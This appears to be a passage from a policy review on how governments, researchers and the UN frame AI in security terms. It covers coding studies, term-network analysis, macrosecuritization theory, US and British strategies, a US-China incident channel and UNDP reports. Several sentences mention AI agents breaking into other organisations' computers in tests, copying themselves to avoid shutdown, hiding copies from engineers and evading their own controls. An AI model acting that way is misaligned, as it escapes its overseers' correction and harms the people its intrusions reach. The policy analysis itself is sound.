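Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American "speech acts", meaning documents and statements whose authors have enough authority to influence how others see AI. The texts came from government institutions, scientific and technical organisations, and the press. They found the government texts by searching departmental websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI in connection with national security, technological risks or emerging threats.

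The researchers took their first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading, making 30 in all. The most frequent were "security" (1,367 codings), "risk" (1,135), "control" (659) and "militarization" (575). The table shows how many times some of the codes occurred together.

| Code | With "risk" | With "threat" | With "adversary" | With "catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
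| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 | 29 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 | 41 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 | 0 |

Passages about militarization mentioned an adversary fairly often, while passages about regulation hardly ever did. "Militarization" occurred with "adversary" 18 times and with "risk" 27 times, whereas "regulation" occurred with "adversary" only once and with "risk" 66 times.

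Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells illustrate the difference by comparing a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings in the commission's report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% in the report and 20.32% in the order. "Risk" alone made up 42.24% of the order's codings. The commission's report referred to China 696 times.

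From this they conclude that security and defence bodies tend to name an adversary and call for urgent action, while executive departments tend to treat AI as a risk they can manage with rules and monitoring. They attribute the difference mainly to each institution's purpose. Two of the 25 texts did neither. One of these, a 2024 State Department text, discussed AI as an ordinary policy matter.

None of the government texts that name an adversary relies on the idea that AI is a non-human threat. In the commission's report, the enemy is China, which might use AI or develop it first. The executive order comes closer to describing a danger without an enemy, but it treats that danger as a matter for regulators.

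The two documents differ greatly, but an institution's mission is only one possible reason. An executive order gives instructions to agencies, so it is bound to contain many rules, and a commission on national security will naturally write about armed forces. In a third document, the report *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, "militarization" made up 43.7% of codings, far more than in the commission's report. The Congressional Research Service, which published this third report, is a nonpartisan office that explains policy issues to legislators and has no defence mission. Its analysts presumably wrote about military matters because that was the subject they had to explain.

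Party politics may also have affected the framing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this evidence inconclusive, partly because Trump's orders differed. His 2019 order stressed protecting America's lead in AI, while a 2020 order on the government's use of AI was closer to the language of risk. A sample of 25 texts, only some of them from government, is too small to separate the effects of mission, subject and party.

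The choice of texts also limits the findings. The search was for documents about security and risk, so the results cannot show how often American officials talk about AI in those terms. Levy made a similar objection to Homer-Dixon's studies of scarcity, all of which concerned places where violence had broken out. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did keep texts that were nuanced or contradicted one another, which reduces the danger of finding only what they expected. But they do not list all 25 texts, and they say little about what the press articles contained. Anyone repeating the count would need the commission's interim report of 2019, which they cite, rather than the much longer final report of 2021.

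The study reports no measure of agreement between coders. It also publishes no definitions of its codes, so "control" could mean export controls, government control or human control over an AI system. Some of its classifications are debatable. It classes the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research organisation, as threat-based. The statement is a single sentence saying that the risk of extinction from AI should have the same global priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It names no enemy and proposes no exceptional measure, so another coder might have called it risk-based.

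*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines AI companies, which were not one of the three groups. It finds that they thoroughly adopted the language of national security in their responses to the US government's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, argued that open markets and policies that favour "technological dynamism" best served national security. Companies can therefore use security language to ask for fewer rules, although in the corpus of Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells that language mostly accompanied military responses.

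### The case for managing risks

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the risk-based approach. In their view, talk of threats lets governments bypass normal decision-making, diverts money from other needs and keeps the public in a constant state of crisis. They acknowledge that the language of risk can spread a vague and lasting sense of insecurity, and may lead people to watch themselves and accept danger as normal. In the long term, they want to move AI into ordinary politics, where governments weigh it against other goods.

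They point out that many proposals never needed to be security policy. Biden's order required companies to report how they trained and tested their largest models, much as drug makers and aircraft manufacturers already do. However, they think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of capability. At the other extreme, in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

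Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's preference for regulation over emergency programmes is reasonable, but it does not follow from their coding. Counting the word "regulation" in an executive order cannot show that regulation works better. That would require comparing what happened after governments took each approach. They rely instead on earlier theory and the record of other issues that governments have securitized. Their argument is weakest where a danger develops within hours, because lasting rules help then only if the government adopted them beforehand.

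### The United States, the European Union and China

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official texts from three jurisdictions, covering 2023 to 2025. The texts include the European Union's AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, but the paper does not give the total number of documents. A program did the counting, so no one had to judge each passage, but researchers still had to choose the documents, the terms and the cut-off points.

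The program recorded which terms appeared within the same stretch, or window, of 15 words. It then calculated whether each pair shared a window more often than chance would predict, using a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. Suppose that out of 1,000 windows, "safety" appears in 100, "health" in 50, and both in 25. By chance, they would appear together in 5 windows. The numerator is log₂(0.025 / 0.005), or about 2.32, the denominator is about 5.32, and the score is 0.44. A score of 0 means that two terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they always appear together.

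Guo and Zhang used these links to draw a network of terms for each jurisdiction. A term's degree centrality is the share of other terms it is linked to. Eigenvector centrality also counts how well connected those terms are, and Guo and Zhang treat it as a sign of how a government puts its policy into practice.

| Measure | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk (0.367) | Risk (0.388) | *Anquan*, "safety" or "security" (0.286) |
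| Highest eigenvector scores | Conformity assessment, notified body, quality management | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling, content |
| Terms closest to "safety" (NPMI) | Health (0.517), security (0.319) | Robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | Stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226) |

According to Guo and Zhang, the EU, the United States and China each govern AI as a different kind of thing. The EU treats it as a product that must be certified before sale, through checks that it meets the law (conformity assessment) and organisations that carry out such checks (notified bodies). The United States treats it as a system that engineers can make perform better and whose risks differ between sectors such as banking and schools. China treats it as infrastructure that the state must keep stable, mainly by controlling what it produces. Guo and Zhang call this "structural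 incommensurability", meaning that governments use the same words for different things and so cannot align their rules through technical adjustments alone.

No foreign enemy appears among the leading terms for any of the three governments. Even in China, where "threat" is fairly close to *anquan*, the closest term is "stability". This suggests that all three governments can write rules for AI without naming an adversary. They may still see one, since the documents Guo and Zhang name concern civilian regulation and general principles, and a defence ministry's plans would probably look different.

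The evidence for the three descriptions is uneven. The European result is solid, since "health" occurs 83 times in the EU texts, often close to "safety". In the American texts, the strongest link to "safety" is with "robustness", which occurs in just 15 windows. The window moves forward one word at a time, so a single mention of a word falls within 15 windows. This link therefore seems to rest on one mention, as does the next strongest, with "reliability", and both mentions could come from the same sentence.

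The American network also fits the description less well than Guo and Zhang suggest. "Risk" is linked to 19 of the 49 other terms, but "right" is linked to 18, three more than in the European network. By this measure, rights are at least as prominent in the American texts as in the European ones.

Language is part of the explanation for China, because *anquan* means both safety and security and the program could not have distinguished them. German also has one word for both, *Sicherheit*, but that doesn't show that German speakers confuse the two ideas. The links between *anquan* and terms such as "stability" and "filing" are better evidence than the shared word.

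Governments whose policies are worded differently may still be able to cooperate. Countries with different procedures for approving aircraft, for example, accept many of one another's certificates. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that their study leaves out smaller powers and that policy texts describe how governments intend to act, which may differ from how officials enforce the rules. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of the AI policies of 13 African countries and the African Union, similarly notes that national strategies often contain ambitions that exceed what a government can carry out in the near term.

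### Which uses of AI are easiest to securitize

Studies of political texts describe what officials have already said. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) tries to predict the uses of AI that officials will manage to turn into security matters. Max offers a theory without data and calls for others to test it.

Max divides AGI into "low AGI", commercial systems for the public whose developers answer to regulators and customers, and "high AGI", systems that states develop in secret for war, intelligence and survival. The terms come from an old distinction in international relations between low politics, such as trade, and high politics, such as war.

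The prediction relies on construal-level theory from psychology, which holds that people think about nearby things concretely and about distant things abstractly. A programmer who uses a commercial model every day has seen it succeed and fail, and can compare an official's warning with that experience. Hardly anyone has seen a rival state's secret military AI, so a warning about it meets little resistance. Max therefore expects officials to securitize military AI fairly easily and commercial AI with difficulty.

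Three conditions could make commercial AI easier to securitize:

- its capabilities come close to offering a decisive military advantage;
- the government moves development behind official secrecy, so that fewer people have direct experience of it; or
- rivalry between states makes audiences readier to believe warnings.

Max cites the October 2022 US export controls on advanced chips, which turned an ordinary trade into a matter of national security. European companies that have had good experiences with Chinese technology have been slower to accept American warnings about it.

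Direct experience of AI can alarm people as well as reassure them. The heads of leading AI companies and many researchers, who knew these systems better than almost anyone, signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Max would have expected them to resist such a claim. If Max is right, it should also be hard to persuade the public that a widely used AI agent is a threat in itself.

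Max also predicts that cooperation on commercial AI can continue indefinitely alongside military rivalry, citing 2020 research on how trade and energy links between the EU and Russia survived years of political crisis. But the EU cut off most of its imports of Russian oil and gas after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the example now suggests that a serious enough crisis can end such cooperation.

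### Macrosecuritization and great-power rivalry

Most of the scientific and technical texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied are about protecting humanity, not the United States. This is macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. These texts include three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists. The statements warn of catastrophic risks and call for international governance.

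The term "macrosecuritization" comes from *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009). Securitization theory had concentrated on states and similar groups because they easily come to see one another as threats, and because it is harder to find an audience for claims about threats to individuals or the whole world. Humanity as a whole has no rival group to define itself against. A macrosecuritization can combine many smaller claims into a claim about one large danger. During the Cold War, for example, governments fitted local conflicts into a worldwide struggle between communism and its opponents.

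The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears explained in a 2023 dissertation why attempts to protect humanity so often fail. According to its abstract, which appears in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, no world authority can speak and act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders hear one account in which the danger threatens everybody and calls for joint restraint, and a competing account of the same danger in which the nation is at risk from its rivals and has to stay ahead of them. When the national account prevails, leaders fear the rival more than the danger itself.

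Sears named three factors that influence which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how strong the domestic groups on each side are, and what political leaders believe about the threat. He studied the failed attempt between 1942 and 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014.

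*Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this theory to *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay on AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. It counts 31 mentions of "national security" in the essay and 6 of "humanity". Of 7 uses of "existential", 3 refer to a race with China and only 1 clearly refers to a danger that AI poses to humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also classed the essay as a case of national, threat-based securitization. Their agreement supports this reading, although the essay is easy to classify because Aschenbrenner says outright that the United States must win.

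The dissertation surveys ten dangers, and *Against Aschenbrenner* lists the efforts against four of them as full or partial successes: the hole in the ozone layer, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. All four efforts began during the Cold War, so great-power rivalry alone cannot be enough to cause failure. Sears's other two influences might explain why some efforts succeeded and others failed, but with so few cases it is hard to tell which one mattered. Success is also hard to judge. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the biological weapons convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it.

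Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) explain the failures differently in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They examined the atomic energy talks and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992, and argue that in a world of sovereign states, policymakers tend to "eternalize" global dangers, treating them as permanent conditions.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work and stresses timing. In 1945 people still disagreed about whether the atomic bomb threatened all of humanity. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around the bomb and found it hard to give up. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says the same pattern may "possibly" apply to AI. This would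 happen if companies and armies came to depend on AI systems before governments agreed on how dangerous they were.

### When national measures protect others

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept much of Sears's account but dispute that national security always works against the security of humanity. For example, a government worried that terrorists could use AI to design a biological weapon might require companies to limit what their models can do in biology. It might also tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA. It would do this to protect its own citizens, but people in other countries would be safer too.

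This can happen even when the motive is rivalry. If the United States made AI companies guard the files that contain their most advanced models to stop China copying them, the files would also be harder for terrorists and criminals to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this with American policy on biological weapons. The United States ended its own programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, which lowered the risk for everybody. States gave up these programmes for national reasons before they negotiated a treaty.

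They also describe how national measures could make everyone less safe. Governments might put AI into weapons, spend more on the race and take less care. In an extreme case, a state that feared falling permanently behind might bomb its rival's data centres. They conclude that the effect depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on which danger it has in mind and how it responds.

Their reply holds for dangers that any state would want to avoid, such as an AI agent that copies itself across borders, because one country's system for detecting it early would also help its neighbours. It does not hold where a government wants to be ahead, since one country's lead is another's disadvantage. Some measures serve both aims. Better guarding of a company's models keeps them from terrorists, but a government that feels safe from theft might then tell the company to develop the next model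 faster.

### Findings that events may have overtaken

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use the order as their main example of risk-based language, and Guo and Zhang include it in their American corpus, so their findings describe an approach that the White House has since abandoned. If ordinary departments under Trump now write about AI mainly in terms of rivals, party politics would explain the earlier difference better than each institution's mission. The finding that the EU treats AI as a product to certify is more likely to last, because the AI Act remains in force.

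In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Officials discussing such events may describe the AI agent itself as the adversary. A new study would therefore need one code for foreign adversaries and another for AI systems described as adversaries. With a single code, researchers could mistake growing fear of AI agents for growing fear of China. The agents also came from commercial developers, so Max's expectation that commercial AI will resist securitization may no longer hold.

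The American and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI. That is more cooperation between rivals than Sears's theory would suggest. But he counted an effort as a success only if states did enough to reduce or remove the danger, and an agreement to talk does not meet that standard.

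## Where governments and the United Nations place AI

Officials who write a security strategy or a list of national risks can treat AI as a tool of rival states, as a hazard in its own right like a flood or a reactor accident, or as a danger to people's lives and livelihoods. American documents of 2025 and 2026 mostly take the first approach, although the later ones also cover malfunctions. British officials have listed AI with slow-moving risks such as climate change, while the United Nations Development Programme focuses mainly on AI's effects on people.

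### American strategies and assessments

Four documents show how the second Trump administration describes AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) set out the administration's priorities in November 2025. In March 2026 the intelligence agencies released their annual threat assessment, which Defense One covered in *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). In June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the armed forces and intelligence agencies instructions for buying and using AI, and its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) followed in August.

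| Document | Deciding words | Source of danger |
|---|---|---|
| White House strategy, November 2025 | AI is among the technologies that "will decide the future of military power" | Rivals that take the lead |
| Threat assessment, March 2026, as Defense One describes it | A "defining technology for the 21st century", with China "the most capable competitor" | Rivals and criminals; autonomous weapons |
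| White House memorandum, June 2026 | An advantage over "any and all adversaries", but also "intentional or unintentional performance degradation" | Rivals, suppliers and malfunctions |
| White House science strategy, August 2026 | Artificial general intelligence could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats" | Rivals, and a future technology with no enemy named |

The November strategy mentions AI five times and never describes it as a hazard. Its goals include having American AI standards lead the world and using cheap energy to help the country keep its advantage. It lists AI among the technologies most important to military power, and presents it as something to sell to the Gulf states and invest in across the Middle East.

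In one broader sentence, the administration says it wants infrastructure that can withstand natural disasters, thwart foreign threats and "prevent or mitigate any events that might harm the American people". Like Ullman's 1983 definition, this includes events that nobody intended, so the agent's blackout would qualify. But the administration deliberately keeps the strategy's list of interests short, reasoning that "to focus on everything is to focus on nothing". Paris made much the same complaint about human security.

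According to Defense One, the threat assessment lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups as the enduring threats and describes AI as a force that shapes each of them. The article's headline makes a stronger claim, calling AI "a top global threat". Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told senators about extortionists who had used "an AI tool" against governments, health services and religious institutions. In that case, the threat came from people misusing AI. The assessment also warned that engineers must reduce the dangers of autonomy in weapons before armed forces deploy them widely. An autonomous weapon can kill the wrong people without enemy interference, so the agencies did treat AI as a hazard here.

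Such a list can omit a danger for political reasons. Officials who discussed the 2024 assessment in the Senate warned about AI in election interference and propaganda. But Defense One found hardly anything on these uses in the 2026 report or at the hearing. That same week, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, said AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level".

The intelligence agencies once used the heading "Human Security" for dangers without an enemy. *The Meaning of Security*, a report from the Washington research organisation New America, compares the agencies' assessments from 2010 to 2019. The 2010 assessment had separate sections on climate change and health. In 2015 the agencies merged these under "Human Security", and they still used the heading in 2019 for epidemics, extreme weather and displaced people. An AI failure that closed hospitals would have fitted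 there, but in 2026 the agencies connected AI mainly with rivals.

The June memorandum goes furthest towards treating AI as something that can fail on its own. It requires systems adopted by the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is nearly the opposite of loss of control. The memorandum's definition of "AI incident response" covers technical malfunctions as well as attacks, so a team would respond before anyone knew whether an enemy had caused the incident.

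The memorandum also treats companies as a source of danger, which fits neither framework well. It requires that no "commercial entity or adversary" be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or alter it substantially without the government's approval. An American company that switched off its model in wartime would not be an enemy, but the soldiers relying on the model would be as badly off as if an enemy had disabled it. All these rules protect the government's own systems, so they would not cover an agent that blacked out a city while working for a power company.

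The new memorandum replaced one that President Biden had signed in October 2024. Biden's national security adviser, Sullivan (2024), called the earlier memorandum the country's first strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*. In the new version, Trump complains that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy, but he still orders a joint strategy for managing AI risks within 120 days. The emphasis therefore shifted with the change of president, but the language of risk remained. The academic coding of earlier texts left open whether party alone explains the framing of AI, and this continuity is some evidence that it does not.

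The August strategy names three technologies that could transform security, including biotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AGI). It warns that an adversary might use biotechnology to develop engineered weapons, but it does not say who would pose the new threats it mentions from AGI. It proposes that the United States lead in all three technologies so that no breakthrough takes it by surprise. This makes sense if the danger is a rival's breakthrough, but the leading country would probably be the first to face the danger of an AGI escaping its developers' control.

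### The British risk register and the AI Security Institute

Britain's National Risk Register lists both attacks and accidents, so a risk can be included without a hostile actor behind it. The 2023 edition classed AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance. Chronic risks wear down the economy, the community or national security over a long time. In 2025 the government moved them to a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

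The register's listing of AI as a chronic risk is one of the clearest cases of a government classing AI as a hazard. The term "chronic" suits companies gradually replacing control-room staff until nobody can run the grid by hand, but it fits poorly with an agent that blacks out a city in one evening. The register covers that kind of event under an acute risk, failure of the national electricity network, which planners assess mainly by its consequences.

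Britain's National Security Strategy of June 2025 is closer to the American documents. One of its three main aims is to build sovereign and asymmetric capabilities, and AI is among the technologies in which the government wants the country to be strong. The same government can list AI as a hazard in one document and an asset in another without contradicting itself, much as it does with nuclear power.

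In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government had set up the institute in 2023 to test advanced models. It said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

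Every example in the announcement involves a person who intends harm, but bias can harm people without anyone intending it. A program that wrongly turns down disabled people for benefits can take away their income, which would make it a matter of economic security in UNDP's sense. The new name therefore moved the institute's stated focus towards human threats and away from one kind of danger to people. Its research changed less than its stated focus. It went on studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

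### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Banks and listed companies have long used similar arrangements to catch internal mistakes and fraud, so the accord addresses danger from the companies' own conduct and not only from foreign governments.

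Trump signed an executive order on the same day. It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and calls for a proposed federal definition, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*. The new term makes official documents harder to interpret because researchers often use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but under the order it can refer to an ordinary chatbot.

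Five days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that Trump sees AI as a matter of rivals and secrets, but he described the task more broadly. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* quotes him as saying that the force would keep America in the lead and "improve the lives of all Americans". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force would also consult consumers, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure.

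The force's reported charter deals largely with hazards. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, members will examine biological threats and risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. They have 120 days to report to the president, and must also address civil liberties and the harm excessive regulation could do. Members will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. That wording could cover both a criminal who tricks a model into helping him and a model that evades its own controls.

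Clayton has called AI "both an opportunity and a threat". He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and has cited it and the Federal Reserve as models for managing risk. Rovner's warning about giving climate work to spies therefore applies only in part, because Clayton has experience of regulation as well as access to secrets. Still, the named members come mainly from defence, intelligence and competition policy, so if they assess the danger to jobs or patients, they will need help from departments that press accounts do not mention.

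The force hardly counts as securitization by Wæver's definition. Its leader runs the intelligence community and its name sounds military, but its first product is a report, and nobody has suspended normal rules. Its critics want stronger measures. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, told CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy backed by the authority of Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer doubted that it would lead to concrete protections.

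### The American and Chinese incident channel

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, but the White House refers to "SI incidents" and Beijing to "AI incidents". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November.

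Xi and Trump described the subject differently. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting AI to stay "always under human control", which implies that people could lose control of the technology itself. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is".

The American announcement does not define an incident. Arab48's Arabic article *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out that it also leaves open who will run the channel and how. The best clue to what counts as an incident is Arab48's report that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said before the summit that the two sides had discussed AI agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Neither danger involves an attack by a government, so Washington and Beijing could discuss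 both without accusing each other.

Specialists whom the American government's broadcaster interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested where the line might run:

- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected a notification when an autonomous agent gained unauthorised access to computers in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people, property or the economy, for instance if an AI system knocked out a hospital's computers by accident.
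- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought that any incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

Triolo's threshold depends on what the agent did and Chan's on how much harm followed. An official could apply either within hours, without knowing anyone's motive. Sisson's distinction requires officials to judge intent, which may take weeks. In RAND's exercise, the right way to treat China depended on who the attacker was. A rule based on access or harm would let officials begin talking before they had identified the attacker.

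Triolo also said that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The American side of the channel therefore depends partly on Clayton's group, the Super Intelligence Force, which has yet to recommend whether the United States should do so.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described AI as both a shared risk and a contest. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to compare methods of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", but said they should have no illusions about their differences. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the September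 agreement might already be close to the most that the two countries' relations would allow.

The United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and on 23 September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed its members. The Associated Press reported that they had described AI as a possible risk to everyone. The referent object in such a warning is humanity, which makes it an attempt at macrosecuritization. A briefing is not binding, however, and the Council can order sanctions only after finding a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Arias's explanation for island states' caution on climate change may also apply to AI. Countries without a permanent seat would lose influence over AI if the Council took charge of it, and most have no leading AI company through which to regain it.

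### AI in UNDP's reports

UNDP's approach starts with people. Its *2022 Special Report on Human Security* (2022) lists digital technologies among the threats that had become more prominent, along with inequality, conflict and health systems that struggled with new challenges such as COVID-19. The chapter on digital technology covers cybercrime and technical failures, harm through social media, decisions by AI systems, and unequal access to new inventions. As in the 1994 report, only some of these threats have a culprit.

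The special report came out in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It deals mainly with AI systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or a visit from the police. If a lender trains a program on past decisions, the program may keep refusing people the lender used to turn away unfairly. This harms the applicants whether or not anyone at the lender intended it. Such harm fits easily into UNDP's framework. A system that copies itself to avoid being switched off is harder to place, because the seven categories of 1994 describe what people need and do not cover a danger that adapts.

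The *Human Development Report 2025* is largely about AI and is much more hopeful. UN News' *'Alarming' slowdown in human development* reports that progress in health, education and income had stalled after the COVID-19 pandemic, and that UNDP thought AI could help restart it. Achim Steiner, the head of UNDP, called the slowdown "a very real threat".

According to UN News, UNDP sees AI as reflecting and amplifying the values and inequalities of the societies that use it, rather than as "an autonomous force". This is close to the view of AI as a tool, except that the user is a whole society and the harm need not be deliberate. It also explains why the UNDP report's remedies include modernising schools and health services and designing AI to work with people instead of competing with them.

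UNDP's term "amplifier" describes biased lending well. It is less apt for an agent that hides its copies from engineers, because knowing about existing inequalities does not help the engineers decide where to look next. UNDP has a practical reason for using the term, since governments that see AI as an outside force may feel they have little say over it. But that is an argument about what people should believe, and it does not establish how AI agents behave.

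UNDP also sees danger in not having AI. The United States received $70.2 billion of AI investment in 2024 and hosts about half of the world's data centres, while many countries in sub-Saharan Africa lack the electricity and internet connections AI requires. On this view, a clinic's inability to use a diagnostic program could be a human security problem, as could a program that gives the wrong dose.

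### AI as a means of protection

*AI For Human Security* (Corrigan, 2024), a Technical University of Munich paper, makes the case for using AI to protect people. It focuses on freedom from fear, covering civilians in war, humanitarian disasters, human rights and mass atrocities. Corrigan writes that a human security perspective places less emphasis on where a crisis came from than on what it does to people.

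Some aid organisations already use AI to predict and respond to crises. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies uses machine learning to forecast extreme weather and automatically allocates resources to an area once the forecast passes a set threshold. The UN refugee agency built Project Jetson to predict where people will flee. The World Food Programme combines data on weather, conflict, prices and nutrition to estimate hunger almost as it happens. Other programs turn satellite pictures into flood maps for rescue teams.

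A forecast saves lives only if somebody has food or boats to send and the forecast is right often enough. Suppose a model gives ten flood warnings and six are followed by floods. The agency has moved supplies needlessly four times, which may still be worthwhile if moving them costs $50,000 and hundreds of people would die if they arrived late. If the model also misses floods in districts with few weather stations, people there may get less help than before because supplies have gone elsewhere. Corrigan's examples show that agencies use these tools, but measuring how well the tools protect people would require comparing these districts with similar ones that didn't use them.

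The same tools can also endanger people. Face recognition helps refugees to find missing children, but a government could use it to find dissidents. Corrigan suggests that AI might help armies to tell hospitals from military targets. She also cites critics who argued that the claimed accuracy of Israel's target-selection system in Gaza helped to justify more bombing. Her condition for using AI is that it should support human decisions without replacing them. This is hard to ensure in practice, since an officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target mostly relies on the system's choice.

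### Economic security and young workers

UNDP's first category, economic security, means having an assured income. Of the dangers people associate with AI, job loss is one of the easiest to check against data.

Three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, have studied American payroll records since 2025 in a project called *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. In their August 2026 update, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", so they are not claiming that AI has put workers in general out of a job.

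The 19% is a gap between groups, not the share of young people who were dismissed. Suppose exposed and less exposed jobs each start with 100 young workers. If the less exposed jobs grow to 110 and the exposed ones shrink to 89, the gap is 19%, because 89 is 81% of 110, but employment in the exposed jobs has fallen by only 11%. Some of that fall may come from graduates who were never hired into those jobs and found other work.

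Remote work is a rival explanation. Many jobs that AI can help with, such as programming and customer service, are also jobs that people can do from home. Beginners learn a lot by sitting next to experienced colleagues, so a company whose staff work from home may prefer to hire people who already know the job. The number of young employees would then fall even if AI did not exist.

One way to separate the explanations is to compare jobs that are equally exposed to AI but differ in whether people can do them from home. Remote work is the better explanation if young people lose ground only in jobs that can be done from home, while AI becomes more likely if they lose ground in both kinds. In a related check in the first version of their study, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors left out occupations suited to remote work, and the decline remained. This weakens the remote-work explanation but does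 not rule it out, because excluding those occupations also removes much of the office work in which AI is most useful.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, that would not show that economic security had collapsed. UNDP's category concerns whether people have an income, which figures on employment by occupation do not measure. A graduate who becomes an electrician instead of a programmer has an income, while one who finds no work and has no right to benefits does not. Lower employment among young people in one group of jobs is a reason to watch their incomes, but by itself it probably falls short of the severe and widespread harm that later definitions of human security require.

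The 2025 White House strategy uses similar words in a different sense. It states that "economic security is fundamental to national security", and uses the term to cover balanced trade, supply chains, factories, energy and finance. Its goals include work for every citizen, and it lists the destruction of jobs among the harms that the country must end, alongside unfair trade and industrial espionage. The strategy thus treats job losses as a security matter most readily when a foreign government's subsidies cause them. It does not mention that an American company's AI could eliminate the same jobs.

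### What people say makes them insecure

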